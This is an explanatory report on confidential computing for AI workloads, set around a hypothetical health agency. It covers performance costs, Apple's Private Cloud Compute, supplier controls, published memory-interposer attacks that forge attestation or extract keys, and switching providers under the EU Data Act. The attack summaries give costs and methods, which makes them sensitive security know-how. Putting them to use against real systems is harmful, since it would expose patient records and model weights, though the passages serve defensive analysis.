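Switching on protection reduced throughput, the work done per second, by very different amounts in recent tests. The table shows the loss in each test.

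| Test | Chip | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | Under 1% to about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal speed, but only two of its 14 results lost 2% or less, and the average loss was 3.9%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that the loss shrank as the model handled more and longer requests together. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed, while the figures in the table divide by the normal speed. It also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer, and it suggests reserving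 15% to 25% extra capacity.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, traced most of the difference to software. Giving the accelerator one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection on, however small the piece. Protection made a simulated step of text generation with about 181 pieces take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled all the pieces into one, protection made the step take only 4% longer. Training a model on eight accelerators was still 10% to 13% slower, because the chips have to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange.

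If the agency's nightly run normally takes six hours, a 3% loss of throughput would add about 11 minutes, and a 17.5% loss would add an hour and a quarter. A 35% loss would add more than three hours, which might make the list late. The agency should therefore test its own model before it signs a contract.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute combines most of these controls in one working service. Apple introduced it in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

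When someone makes such a request on an iPhone, the phone receives a list of available servers. It checks each server's attestation against a public log of Apple's software and encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it. The equipment that routes the request cannot decrypt it. A server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple's staff cannot log in to the server remotely, even during an outage, and the server can send out only predefined logs and measurements.

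Apple also tries to stop an attacker who has compromised one server from directing a particular person's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the phone is authorized to use the service but doesn't identify its owner. The attacker might still read some requests but could not choose whose requests to read.

Apple publishes the software for inspection, gives researchers tools to run it on a Mac, and pays rewards for important findings. Most of what it publishes is compiled code, which is harder to study than source code, and only some of the security-critical source code is public. Apple may also take up to 90 days to release the software after entering it in the log, so a faulty version could handle requests for weeks before outsiders examined it.

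The service still requires a lot of trust in Apple, which designs the server's chip, signs its software and writes the program on the phone that checks both. In June 2026 Apple announced it would also run the service on Google's cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A permanent ledger lists all the hardware in use. Google Cloud says the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, and in July InfoQ (2026) still described the service as a preview.

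The health agency could ask a commercial provider for several of Private Cloud Compute's features, such as servers without a remote login and a public log of releases. It could not move its model to Private Cloud Compute itself, which runs Apple's own models for Apple's devices.

### Controls against the supplier

An update from a coerced supplier would carry a genuine signature, so a provider also needs to control how its suppliers access the machines and when their new code starts to run.

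Remote management features are the most direct route for tampering. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine, reinstall its software or change its settings remotely. Software on the server may also send usage data to its vendor, accept remote support sessions, or stop working if it cannot confirm its licence. A provider can disable the features it doesn't need, as CADA's draft criteria would require for some foreign software, and put the rest behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. If the provider starts by blocking every connection and reopens one only when something breaks, it will also learn which connections the system depends on.

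Staging slows the release of new code. The provider first installs an update on a few test machines and checks for crashes, new outgoing connections or changed permissions. It then installs the update on perhaps 1% of its servers, then 10%, then all of them. Staging catches accidental faults better than sabotage, because malicious code can stay inactive until a set date or until it reaches a particular customer's data.

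Staging also has to cover every channel through which code arrives. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some customers had set CrowdStrike's program to stay on older versions, but the file came through a separate channel that this setting did not cover.

The strictest option is to run with no outside connection and bring in updates on removable drives after inspecting them. This defeats a remote off-switch as long as nothing in the system expires. Licences and certificates often do, so a provider should test the arrangement for a month or more. Attestation also needs preparation because NVIDIA's normal procedure requires contact with the company's servers. A disconnected site would have to store its own copies of the expected values and would not receive notice of certificates that NVIDIA revoked later.

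All of this delays security patches, which can be dangerous. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited in May. Many organisations had not installed it, and the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. Releasing a patch can also increase the danger for organisations that wait to install it, because attackers compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

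It makes more sense to set the delay for a patch according to how exposed a machine is than to let urgent patches skip most of the staging, because a government that coerced a supplier could make it label a malicious update as urgent. A machine with no outside connection can usually wait a few weeks for a patch, while one that accepts requests from the internet may be able to wait only a day or two. With the shorter delay, the agency has to accept more risk from the supplier in return for less risk from other attackers.

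### Evidence to ask for

A provider that has these controls should be able to document them. The health agency could ask for the following before it sends any patient records.

| Evidence | What the agency should check |
| --- | --- |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate | It is active and covers the exact version in use |
| Attestation reports | The agency, or someone it chooses, can verify them |
| Start-up settings | Secure boot is on |
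| Delivery and disposal records | The serial numbers match from arrival to shredding |
| Independent audit | It covers the service that the agency will use |
| List of outgoing connections | Each has a reason, and the provider has tested running without them |
| Patch history | How many days urgent and ordinary patches took |

A module's certificate must match the deployed software or firmware version, not just the product family, according to *FIPS 140-3* by the security vendor Keyfactor. A module that NIST lists as under test has not yet passed. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, are no longer enough for new systems, because NIST's schedule moved them to a historical list after 21 September 2026.

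Requiring an exact match can conflict with patching because a patched module is a new version. One Intel module spent at least 341 days in NIST's validation queue, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. If a serious flaw appears, the agency should usually prefer the patched version and ask for proof that the maker has submitted it for validation.

A machine sold as confidential does not necessarily use secure boot, so its start-up settings are worth asking about separately. Wang and colleagues ran their tests on a confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud with secure boot switched off.

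Audits may cover less than their titles suggest. Every quarter, Apple publishes an independent audit of Private Cloud Compute that covers the previous twelve months. The auditors examine how the company prepares, checks and protects the servers, but give no opinion on the AI services that run on them.

The agency can also ask for a demonstration. The provider would restart a test machine with one altered component, and the agency would see whether its own system withheld the key.

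## How well do anti-tamper controls hold against whoever controls the building?

Confidential computing is meant to stop the health agency's provider from reading patient records while the model processes them. But the provider owns the server, employs the technicians and decides who enters the building. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that defeat this protection with cheap equipment. The attacker has to open the server and, in at least the two most recent attacks, control its software, and a provider can do both.

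All four attacks use an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, and the interposer monitors or interferes with that encrypted traffic. In the table, SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, and SEV-SNP is the current form of AMD's SEV. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

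| Attack | Cost of parts | Access needed | What it exposed | Protections affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | The server's memory slots | SGX memory, which the attacker could read and change; false attestation on AMD | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | The server's memory slots | An SGX attestation key | SGX with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | About three minutes, plus control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys; a program's signing keys on AMD | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5; NVIDIA's indirectly |
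| DDRop (2026) | $159 | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | The memory of a protected Intel virtual machine; forged Intel attestation | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

The costs of the first two attacks come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, and the three-minute figure for TEE.fail comes from *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The $159 for DDRop covers the parts for one device when bought in a batch for ten, and excludes research and assembly labour.

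Operators of protected systems had often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost at around $170,000. They built their own equipment from second-hand parts and extracted keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was "UpToDate", so installing every available patch would not have stopped them. They also tried the attack on live services, including BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could have extracted secrets and traded ahead of users undetected.

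The results for NVIDIA matter most for AI. Asad and Grunseid explain that a customer who uses a protected accelerator checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the accelerator. Chuang and colleagues forged the first and took the second from a different computer, so they could run AI software with no protection while passing both checks. The attack bypassed NVIDIA's chip rather than breaking into it, but either method would expose the agency's records and model weights.

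TEE.fail only monitors the memory traffic, whereas DDRop discards some of the writes, which changes what the processor later reads. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used DDRop to copy the memory of a protected Intel virtual machine in readable form. They then restored the original contents, so the machine kept running and its attestation looked normal.

### Why cheap equipment is enough

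These attacks exploit a tradeoff in how the chips encrypt memory. The encryption hides the data but doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor cannot check whether it is reading the latest version.

Suppose the agency's model marks a patient as "routine", then changes the entry to "urgent" after a new test result. If an interposer discards the second write, the old entry stays in memory. It still decrypts correctly when the processor reads it back, so the patient is missing from the morning list.

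Intel's earlier SGX, on ordinary PCs, protected against this kind of replay, but only for up to 512 MB of memory. The server version supports up to 1 TB. To guarantee freshness, a processor must track the current version of every block of memory. At 64 bytes per block, 512 MB contains about 8 million blocks and 1 TB contains about 17 billion. The processor has no room for 17 billion version numbers, so it would have to store them in the same untrusted memory and check them too, which would slow down every access. Chip makers gave up the guarantee to get the size and speed that cloud customers wanted.

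The encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Somebody watching the traffic can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it, and can sometimes work out what it is. WireTap and TEE.fail used this weakness to obtain keys.

A stolen attestation key does far more damage than a stolen file. In the earlier example, the agency released its decryption key when a signed report gave the value 751. With an Intel key taken from one server, the provider could run the agency's model on an ordinary, unprotected machine and produce a report with the value 751 and a genuine signature. The key doesn't have to come from the provider's data centre, because an attacker could buy a suitable machine and take the key at home. DDRop achieves the same result without stealing a key, because the Intel processor itself signs a false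 description of the attacker's virtual machine.

Neither weakness can be fixed quickly. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic, partly because the older, safer design was too slow.

### "Out of scope"

The chip makers do not dispute the results. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 publication, which had already stated that Intel's server encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. Intel declined to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. It took the same position when TEE.fail extended them to newer processors (Intel's *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP (AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution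 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

This is a reasonable answer for some attackers. A criminal who breaks in over the internet may take over the server's operating system but cannot insert a circuit board into a memory slot. An administrator snooping on a celebrity's medical file usually works from a desk and would need a technician's help to reach the hardware. An Intel technical paper (2026) describes TDX as protection from "the hypervisor, host OS, and cloud administrator", all of which act through software.

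Even against these attackers, the protection depends on the chips having no flaws that software can exploit, and AMD's have had several. XCA's *Mior* (2026), one of a series of attacks on AMD processors, needs no physical access and lets whoever controls the host software read and change protected virtual machines or forge their attestation. *SKYFALL* also recovers data from protected machines through software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover any of these. Anyone who has already copied a key still has it even if a patch fixes the flaw.

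The exclusion fails completely when the provider itself carries out the attack. A government can order it to send a technician to the rack while an administrator prepares the software. Requiring two people to act together offers no protection, because both are following the same order and neither has to be corrupt. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access, insiders and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker could install their device.

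Chuang and colleagues advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". This advice is acceptable for a customer who wants protection from outside hackers, but much less useful to an agency that chose confidential computing because it did not want to trust its provider.

### Checking memory more strictly

Some recent Intel servers have an optional mode that attaches a check value of 28 or 29 bits to each block of memory. If someone alters a block at random, a 28-bit check value has about a 1 in 268 million chance of still matching. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode stores the check values in space normally used for error correction, so the server becomes somewhat less able to recover from ordinary hardware faults.

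The stricter mode stops some of DDRop's attacks. The researchers could read another customer's virtual machine and switch it into debug mode only under Intel's default setting. But the check value contains no version number, so an old block with its old check value still passes. Even in the stricter mode, the researchers could forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had started themselves. A provider could use this to start a copy of the agency's system with a back door, and the agency would send the records to that copy.

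The mode also does not hide repeated values from an attacker who only observes, as in TEE.fail, because its check detects only changes. The agency should still ask for the mode, since it costs little and makes a running machine harder to attack.

The agency can also limit how much data one successful attack exposes. If it encrypts each night's records with a different key, an attacker who breaks into one run gets only that night's patient records. Secret Network, a blockchain service, instead shared a single master key among all its machines. Chuang and colleagues showed that breaking into one of those machines gave them the key to everything.

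### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of chip, but not the building the chip is in. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could divert a customer's connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected services included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

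Several projects therefore add a statement about who holds the machine. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes it in a draft standard. The owner, or somebody acting for it, signs a certificate stating that it owns the processor with a given identity number. The customer then compares that number with the one in the attestation report. Intel's tool makes the certificates valid for five years unless the issuer chooses a shorter period, so a server that the provider sells after two years could carry a valid endorsement for three more if nobody revokes it.

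Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. AMD offers a signing key that identifies the cloud provider, but apparently only cloud companies can get one.

These certificates work well against an outsider who has extracted a key from their own machine. The stolen key is tied to that machine's processor, so a forged report would show an identity number that the provider never endorsed. The certificates don't work against the provider. If the provider installs an interposer in its own data centre, the certificate will still correctly state that the server is in the provider's hands. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them.

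The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, relies less on the provider's word. Its members keep a shared register of where each processor is, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. The evidence can include an in-person visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio beacon. Sakurai criticises the cost of this, but for an agency that distrusts its provider, the extra cost pays for a witness from outside the company, which the cheaper schemes lack. That witness can only confirm where the machine was and what state it was in at the time of the visit.

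### Seals, inspectors and technicians

A sealed rack helps only if the provider cannot replace the seals, so the agency, or an inspector it trusts, should supply the numbered seals and keep the list of numbers. Server memory sometimes fails, and replacing it gives a technician a legitimate reason to open the server and handle the slots that the attacks use. Each repair therefore needs a witness and a new seal.

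Inspections are much more likely to find a device that stays in place than one that is soon removed. If an interposer is in a server for one day a year and an inspector examines the server on four random days, the chance of finding it is about 1.1%. Weekly visits would raise this to about 14%. A key extracted that day remains useful long after the device is gone, and an unbroken seal would then be the only evidence that nobody had tampered with the server.

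Sensors can cover the time between visits if their alarms go directly to the inspector or the agency. The provider could cut the connection, so the agency should treat a lost signal as an alarm and stop sending decryption keys until someone has examined the server. A faulty sensor would then delay the morning list, and an agency that cannot tolerate many delays may be tempted to ignore the alarms. The agency can also stop sending keys when an inspection is missed, which works even if a government forbids the provider to admit the inspector or to explain why.

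Better hardware could make the seals less important. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal chips are a separate product line from AMD's EPYC processors for cloud servers, and a customer cannot simply ask a cloud provider to use them instead.

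Vetting the technicians reduces the chance that one takes a bribe to fit a device. Requiring two technicians at the rack, one employed by the inspector, reduces it further. Neither step stops a supplier's employee from adding an interposer before delivery. Sakurai suggests that owners reset the platform information on new machines where the processor allows it, so that a key stolen earlier becomes useless.

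A lawful order is the hardest case for all of these measures. The provider's vetted technician would probably obey it, and the inspector might have to as well if subject to the same government. An inspector from another country is harder to compel, though the government can still keep them out of the building. Realistically, the agency can make secret access difficult and then withhold its data once the arrangement breaks down, but it cannot take back anything the provider has already copied.

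### Whose signature the agency relies on

All of these remedies start by checking the chip maker's signature. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and the certificates that authenticate their processors and accelerators trace back to keys they control. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. A provider in Lyon with European owners and staff still depends on those keys when it offers confidential computing on these companies' chips.

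A chip maker that misused its keys, or handed them to a government, could make an unprotected machine look protected. That alone would not give it access to the server in Lyon. Somebody would still have to divert the agency's connection to the unprotected machine, as in the Dresden research, or get the provider to cooperate. An endorsement from the owner would make diversion harder, but a chip maker could also sign a report with an endorsed processor's identity number. None of the published attacks involved help from a chip maker.

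Customers also depend on Intel's commercial decisions. In October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next generation of Xeon server processors, Diamond Rapids, and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* says existing machines will have support into the early 2030s. A customer whose software relies on SGX will eventually have to rewrite it, whoever owns the data centre.

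Arm, a British company that licenses its designs to chip makers, has its own form of confidential computing, called CCA. A European manufacturer could in principle build such processors and hold the signing keys itself. But when Sakurai tested TEE Anchor in 2026, no production CCA hardware was available, so the test used an emulator. Even with European keys, the agency would have to trust the new manufacturer as it now trusts Intel, and the processor would need stronger memory protection to withstand an interposer.

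## What does it take to move data and AI workloads to another provider?

A customer that no longer trusts its provider, or the chips in its provider's servers, can move its data and programs to another provider. Copying the data is often the simplest part. The programs must also give the same results with the new provider's tools, and perhaps on different chips, and the customer's staff must learn to run them there.

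Suppose the health agency decides to leave its provider. It has 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of patient files, mostly scans, along with an appointments database, the model, the program that runs it every night, and several years of logs.

### The parts of a workload

The files are the easiest part to move. A scan in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, opens in any hospital's imaging software, whoever stores it. Many providers have also copied the commands of Amazon's storage service, S3, so a customer's programs may need little more than a new address and password. The settings around the files take more work. If the old provider automatically deletes scans after ten years and keeps a second copy in another city, somebody has to set up both rules again at the new provider.

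A database is easy to move if the new provider offers the same one. PostgreSQL, for example, is open source and available from nearly every large provider, so the agency could keep a live copy at the new provider until it switches. But Amazon offers its DynamoDB database as a service only in its own cloud. The agency could export every record from DynamoDB, but its programmers would have to reorganise the records for a different database and rewrite the code that searches them. Moving PostgreSQL can also cause errors, because it often relies on the operating system for alphabetical order. If the agency copies the database files to a server whose version of Linux sorts differently, searches by surname can miss patients until somebody rebuilds the indexes.

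Containers, which package a program with the software it needs, have made applications much easier to move. Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and manages containers, runs at all the large providers. But a container doesn't include the provider's services that the program calls. The agency's nightly run might start when the provider's storage service reports new files, pass the records through the provider's message queue, and send the finished list through the provider's email service. The agency could start the container at the new provider within an hour and then spend weeks replacing those connections.

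Permissions are risky to move because mistakes can go unnoticed. The agency can keep its staff accounts in its own directory and connect them to any provider through an open standard such as OpenID Connect. The rules on what each account may do are harder to move, because each large provider has its own language for them, and a rule in one often has no exact equivalent in another. A translated rule that is too strict stops the nightly run, so somebody fixes it. But if a rule is too loose, the run still works, and people may not notice that a support engineer who should see only error messages can open patient files. The agency therefore needs to test both that permitted actions work and that forbidden ones are blocked.

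Old logs are easy to copy, but the new provider's logs will name and arrange events differently, so an alert for repeated failed logins may not go off after the move. The agency should keep the old logs in their original format, because converting them would break the chain of hashes used to detect tampering. It may not get the old provider's internal records of what its engineers did, so it should settle any open questions about that work before leaving.

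The agency's staff know the old provider's tools but probably not the new one's. They have to run both systems during the move, when mistakes are most likely. Many customers buy help with switching. In *Data Act Cloud* (2026), a survey of 420 business users by the Dutch competition regulator ACM, 52.5% of those who had switched provider had used an intermediary.

The agency could avoid most of this work by using only open-source software and common interfaces from the start. The drawback would be extra upkeep every year, since a provider's own database may need much less than one the agency runs itself. It makes sense to accept dependence on the provider for services the agency could do without for a few months, and to avoid it for the nightly run.

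### Moving an AI system

If the agency uses an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, it can keep the files and run the model on any suitable hardware, as long as the licence allows it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Free programs such as vLLM can load the common formats and accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so the agency may need to change little of its own code.

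Fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, is portable only if the customer gets the result. With an open-weight model, the customer can often save the result as an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original model. With a closed model, the developer normally keeps the tuned weights and gives the customer a name to use when sending requests. A customer that leaves can take its training examples, but must use them to train another model. If doctors marked the right answers in 5,000 examples, the training might take a day, while collecting the examples again could take a year, so the customer has good reason to keep a copy of them.

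#### Search indexes

Many AI systems search documents before they answer. The agency's model, for example, might search a patient's old letters for earlier heart problems. To enable this search, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

Different embedding models turn the same text into different lists of numbers. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the old provider's model turns "chest pain" into (0.9, 0.1) and "broken wrist" into (0.1, 0.9). If the new provider's model reverses these, a search for "chest pain" becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the old index returns entries for "broken wrist". Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the results would look random rather than reversed.

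The agency therefore has to run every passage through the new model. If it has 50 million passages of about 500 tokens (word fragments) each, it has to process 25 billion tokens. At $0.02 per million tokens, which OpenAI has charged for a small embedding model, the job would cost $500. But if the new provider accepts only a million tokens a minute, the job would take 17 days. The agency could not re-run the passages if it had kept the index and thrown away the letters.

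#### Prompts and tests

Prompts, the written instructions to a model, are easy to copy but may not work as well with another model. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changes in formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, changed the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. A format's results with one model were also a poor guide to its results with another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but the agency would still have to test its prompts on the new model.

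A hospital's tests may also be tuned to its old model. A test that looks for the old model's exact wording will fail a new model that gives the right answer in other words. Running both models on the same records is more useful. For example, if the old model flags 300 patients as urgent out of 10,000 records in one night, and the new one flags 320, with 250 on both lists, doctors need to review only the 120 patients flagged by just one model to see which is right more often when they disagree. This review would not reveal urgent patients whom both models missed.

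#### Accelerators

Most AI programs use PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that can run the same instructions on accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD and others. Programs are harder to move when they rely on kernels, small routines that programmers write by hand to get more speed out of one kind of chip. Programmers usually write kernels for NVIDIA's chips in its CUDA system. AMD provides a tool that converts much of this code automatically, but the result may run slowly until someone tunes it. Google's TPU accelerators need completely different kernels. Training a model is harder to move than running a trained one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to NVIDIA's.

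Code that runs on a new chip can still give worse results. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on three makers' chips, reported in September 2025 that faults on its TPU servers had degraded some answers over the previous weeks. One fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Another came from an error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. Anthropic's usual tests had missed both. A health agency with a small technical team would be even less likely to notice that its model had become slightly worse at spotting urgent cases.

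If the agency uses confidential computing, it also has to set up its attestation checks again. It needs the expected start-up values for the new machines, and it must decide which chip makers' signatures to accept before it releases any decryption keys.

The new provider must also have enough accelerators available. If the nightly run takes six hours on eight accelerators, it will take about twelve on four, so a run that starts at midnight will not finish until about noon. A listed price does not guarantee capacity, so the agency should book it before giving notice to the old provider, or test whether a smaller model that runs on older chips flags the same patients.

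### How long the copying takes

The time needed to copy data over a network is its size in bits divided by the speed that the line achieves. The agency's 2 petabytes are 16 million billion bits. If it uses 80% of a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, it sends 8 billion bits a second:

16,000,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

A 1-terabyte model is 2,000 times smaller, so moving it takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The table gives the times for other lines, also at 80% use.

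| Line speed | 1-terabyte model | 50-terabyte database | 2-petabyte archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.8 hours | 5.8 days | 231 days |
| 10 gigabits a second | 17 minutes | 14 hours | 23 days |
| 100 gigabits a second | 1.7 minutes | 1.4 hours | 2.3 days |

EU law normally allows 30 days for the transition to a new provider, so 23 days of copying would leave one week to check the files and resend any damaged ones. Old scans never change, however, so the agency can copy them before the transition begins and send only the new files at the end. It could also send 100 drives of 20 terabytes each by van, although someone would have to fill, encrypt and guard them.

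A thief can copy model weights as quickly as a customer can move them. Someone who gained control of the agency's line could send out a terabyte of weights in 17 minutes, perhaps before anyone had read the first alarm. RAND's limit of one gigabyte a month per researcher would make this theft impractical, but applying the same limit to a customer would make changing providers impractical too. Even at 10 gigabytes a day, a legitimate transfer of one terabyte would take 100 days.

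A provider can keep a strict limit and open a separate route for approved transfers. It could require one of its own staff and one of the customer's to approve each transfer, and encrypt the weights so that only a particular machine at the destination can read them. With an open-weight model, the agency hardly needs this route, because it can download the model again from the developer and move only its adapter. The developer of a closed model can't do this, and it also has to guard any export route it builds.

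### What real moves took and cost

In published cases, copying data takes up only part of the time needed to move to another provider. Dropbox, the file-storage company, spent about two and a half years building its own storage system and moving around 90% of its users' data out of Amazon's cloud, reaching that share in October 2015. It stored about 500 petabytes in total and reported a peak transfer speed of over half a terabit a second. Copying 90% of the data, or 450 petabytes, would take 83 days at that speed, so designing, buying and testing the new system probably took most of the time. Dropbox later told investors that the move had saved about $75 million over two years.

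37signals, a small American software company, moved its applications from the cloud to its own servers in about six months, finishing in 2023. By its own account, it spent about $700,000 on servers and cut its yearly cloud bill from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. Most of the remaining bill was for file storage at Amazon, under a four-year contract that ran until 2025. This case may not be typical, because 37signals had expert engineers and companies whose moves go badly seldom publish the figures.

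In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved the accounts of 5.2 million customers from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived successfully, but the platform failed immediately, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators investigated the failure and later fined it £48.65 million.

A public body can move faster if it moves one service at a time. In 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million messages and calendar entries, from Microsoft's software to open-source programs in six months. The state expected to spend €9 million on its wider software change in 2026 and to save more than €15 million in licence fees.

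ACM's survey is a better guide to how often ordinary moves fail. Of the 172 users who had tried to switch provider, 52 (30%) had not managed it. Of the 120 who had, about three in five found it easy to move their data, but 53% said the old provider had made switching difficult. Between two-fifths and half had to pay the old provider, and a similar share said the move had disrupted their business, but the exact figures are unclear because ACM's summary and results section give them the other way round. ACM did the survey before the EU's switching rules applied, and nearly half of the users worked at companies with fewer than ten employees. An organisation as large as the health agency would probably find switching harder.

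The agency would likely spend more on wages than on transferring the data. Sending out 2 petabytes would cost about $100,000 at $0.05 a gigabyte, Amazon's 2024 list price for very large volumes. Employing ten people at $100,000 a year each to work on the move for six months would cost $500,000.

Estimates for the whole EU are much less reliable. Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026) reports a study that put the cost of CADA at €115 billion over ten years, as governments and companies move workloads and rewrite software. The trade association CCIA Europe commissioned the study, and its members, which include Amazon and Google, would lose business. The figure is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a cost.

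### The EU Data Act's switching rules

The Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" the right to switch to another provider or to their own machines. These services are roughly cloud services, which offer on-demand network access to a shared and adjustable pool of computing resources. The Act covers any provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Public bodies, companies and people on free plans all have the right to switch.

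The EU Data Act also covers some AI services. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that a service that sells companies access to a model by the token is hard to exclude, because the customer is in substance buying computing power. A consumer chatbot probably falls outside the law because its users want answers rather than computing power. Gauci compares it to music streaming, which the European Commission's non-binding guidance of January 2026 treats as outside the rules.

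#### The timetable

Suppose the agency gives notice on 1 March 2027. The provider can require at most two months' notice, so the transition starts by 1 May. It should last no more than 30 days, and the old service must keep running during that time. The agency then has at least another 30 days, until the end of June, to retrieve any data it left behind. After a successful switch, the provider must erase the agency's data.

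If the provider can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it must say so within 14 working days of the request and may then take up to seven months. The agency can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. This right to extend may be the most valuable in the timetable, since even the experts at 37signals needed about six months.

#### What the customer can take

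Exportable data includes the customer's inputs and outputs, and the metadata generated by the customer's use of the service. It excludes material protected by the intellectual property rights or trade secrets of the provider or a third party. The customer can also take digital assets, such as applications, containers and access settings, if its right to use them does not depend on its contract with the old provider.

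The agency could therefore take its patient files, its appointments and an open-weight model it had installed itself, but it could not demand the weights of a closed model. Gauci writes that the law provides no way to obtain training data, model weights or "model outputs as such". However, the definition of exportable data expressly includes output data, so the agency has a good claim to its nightly lists. Its claim to weights that a provider tuned on its examples is less certain. The agency helped to generate them, but they also contain the provider's protected model, and the provider would probably refuse to hand them over.

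#### Different duties for infrastructure and software

A provider that rents out basic infrastructure must take all reasonable measures in its power to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence". This means that the same input gives a materially comparable result at the new provider, for features that both providers offer. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* gives the example of tools that move workloads from one virtualisation technology to another. The old provider does not have to rebuild the customer's system at the new one.

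Providers of platforms and finished software have lighter duties. They must offer open interfaces free of charge and, where the EU has not yet published a standard for that type of service, export the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. A provider with a proprietary database could comply by handing over a well-organised file of records, but the agency would still have to rewrite its programs, so the law helps least with the services that are hardest to leave. A stricter duty might force providers to reveal trade secrets or to stop adding features that competitors lack, and the law explicitly exempts them from developing new technologies to help customers leave.

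Providers must at least warn customers about services that are very complex or costly to leave. The agency should read those warnings before it chooses a database.

#### What providers may charge

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, though the ban does not cover every expense of leaving. Until then, they may pass on only the costs directly linked to switching.

| Charge | From 12 January 2027 |
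| --- | --- |
| Sending the data out for a switch | Banned |
| Help that the law requires | Banned |
| Normal service fees until the contract ends | Allowed |
| A proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early | Allowed |
| Extra help that the customer requests | Allowed, at a price agreed beforehand |
| Data transfers between two providers that the customer uses side by side | Allowed, at cost |

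Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that the customer also pays for its own staff's work. The EU ban on switching fees may change less than it seems to, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began waiving data transfer fees in 2024 for customers leaving completely.

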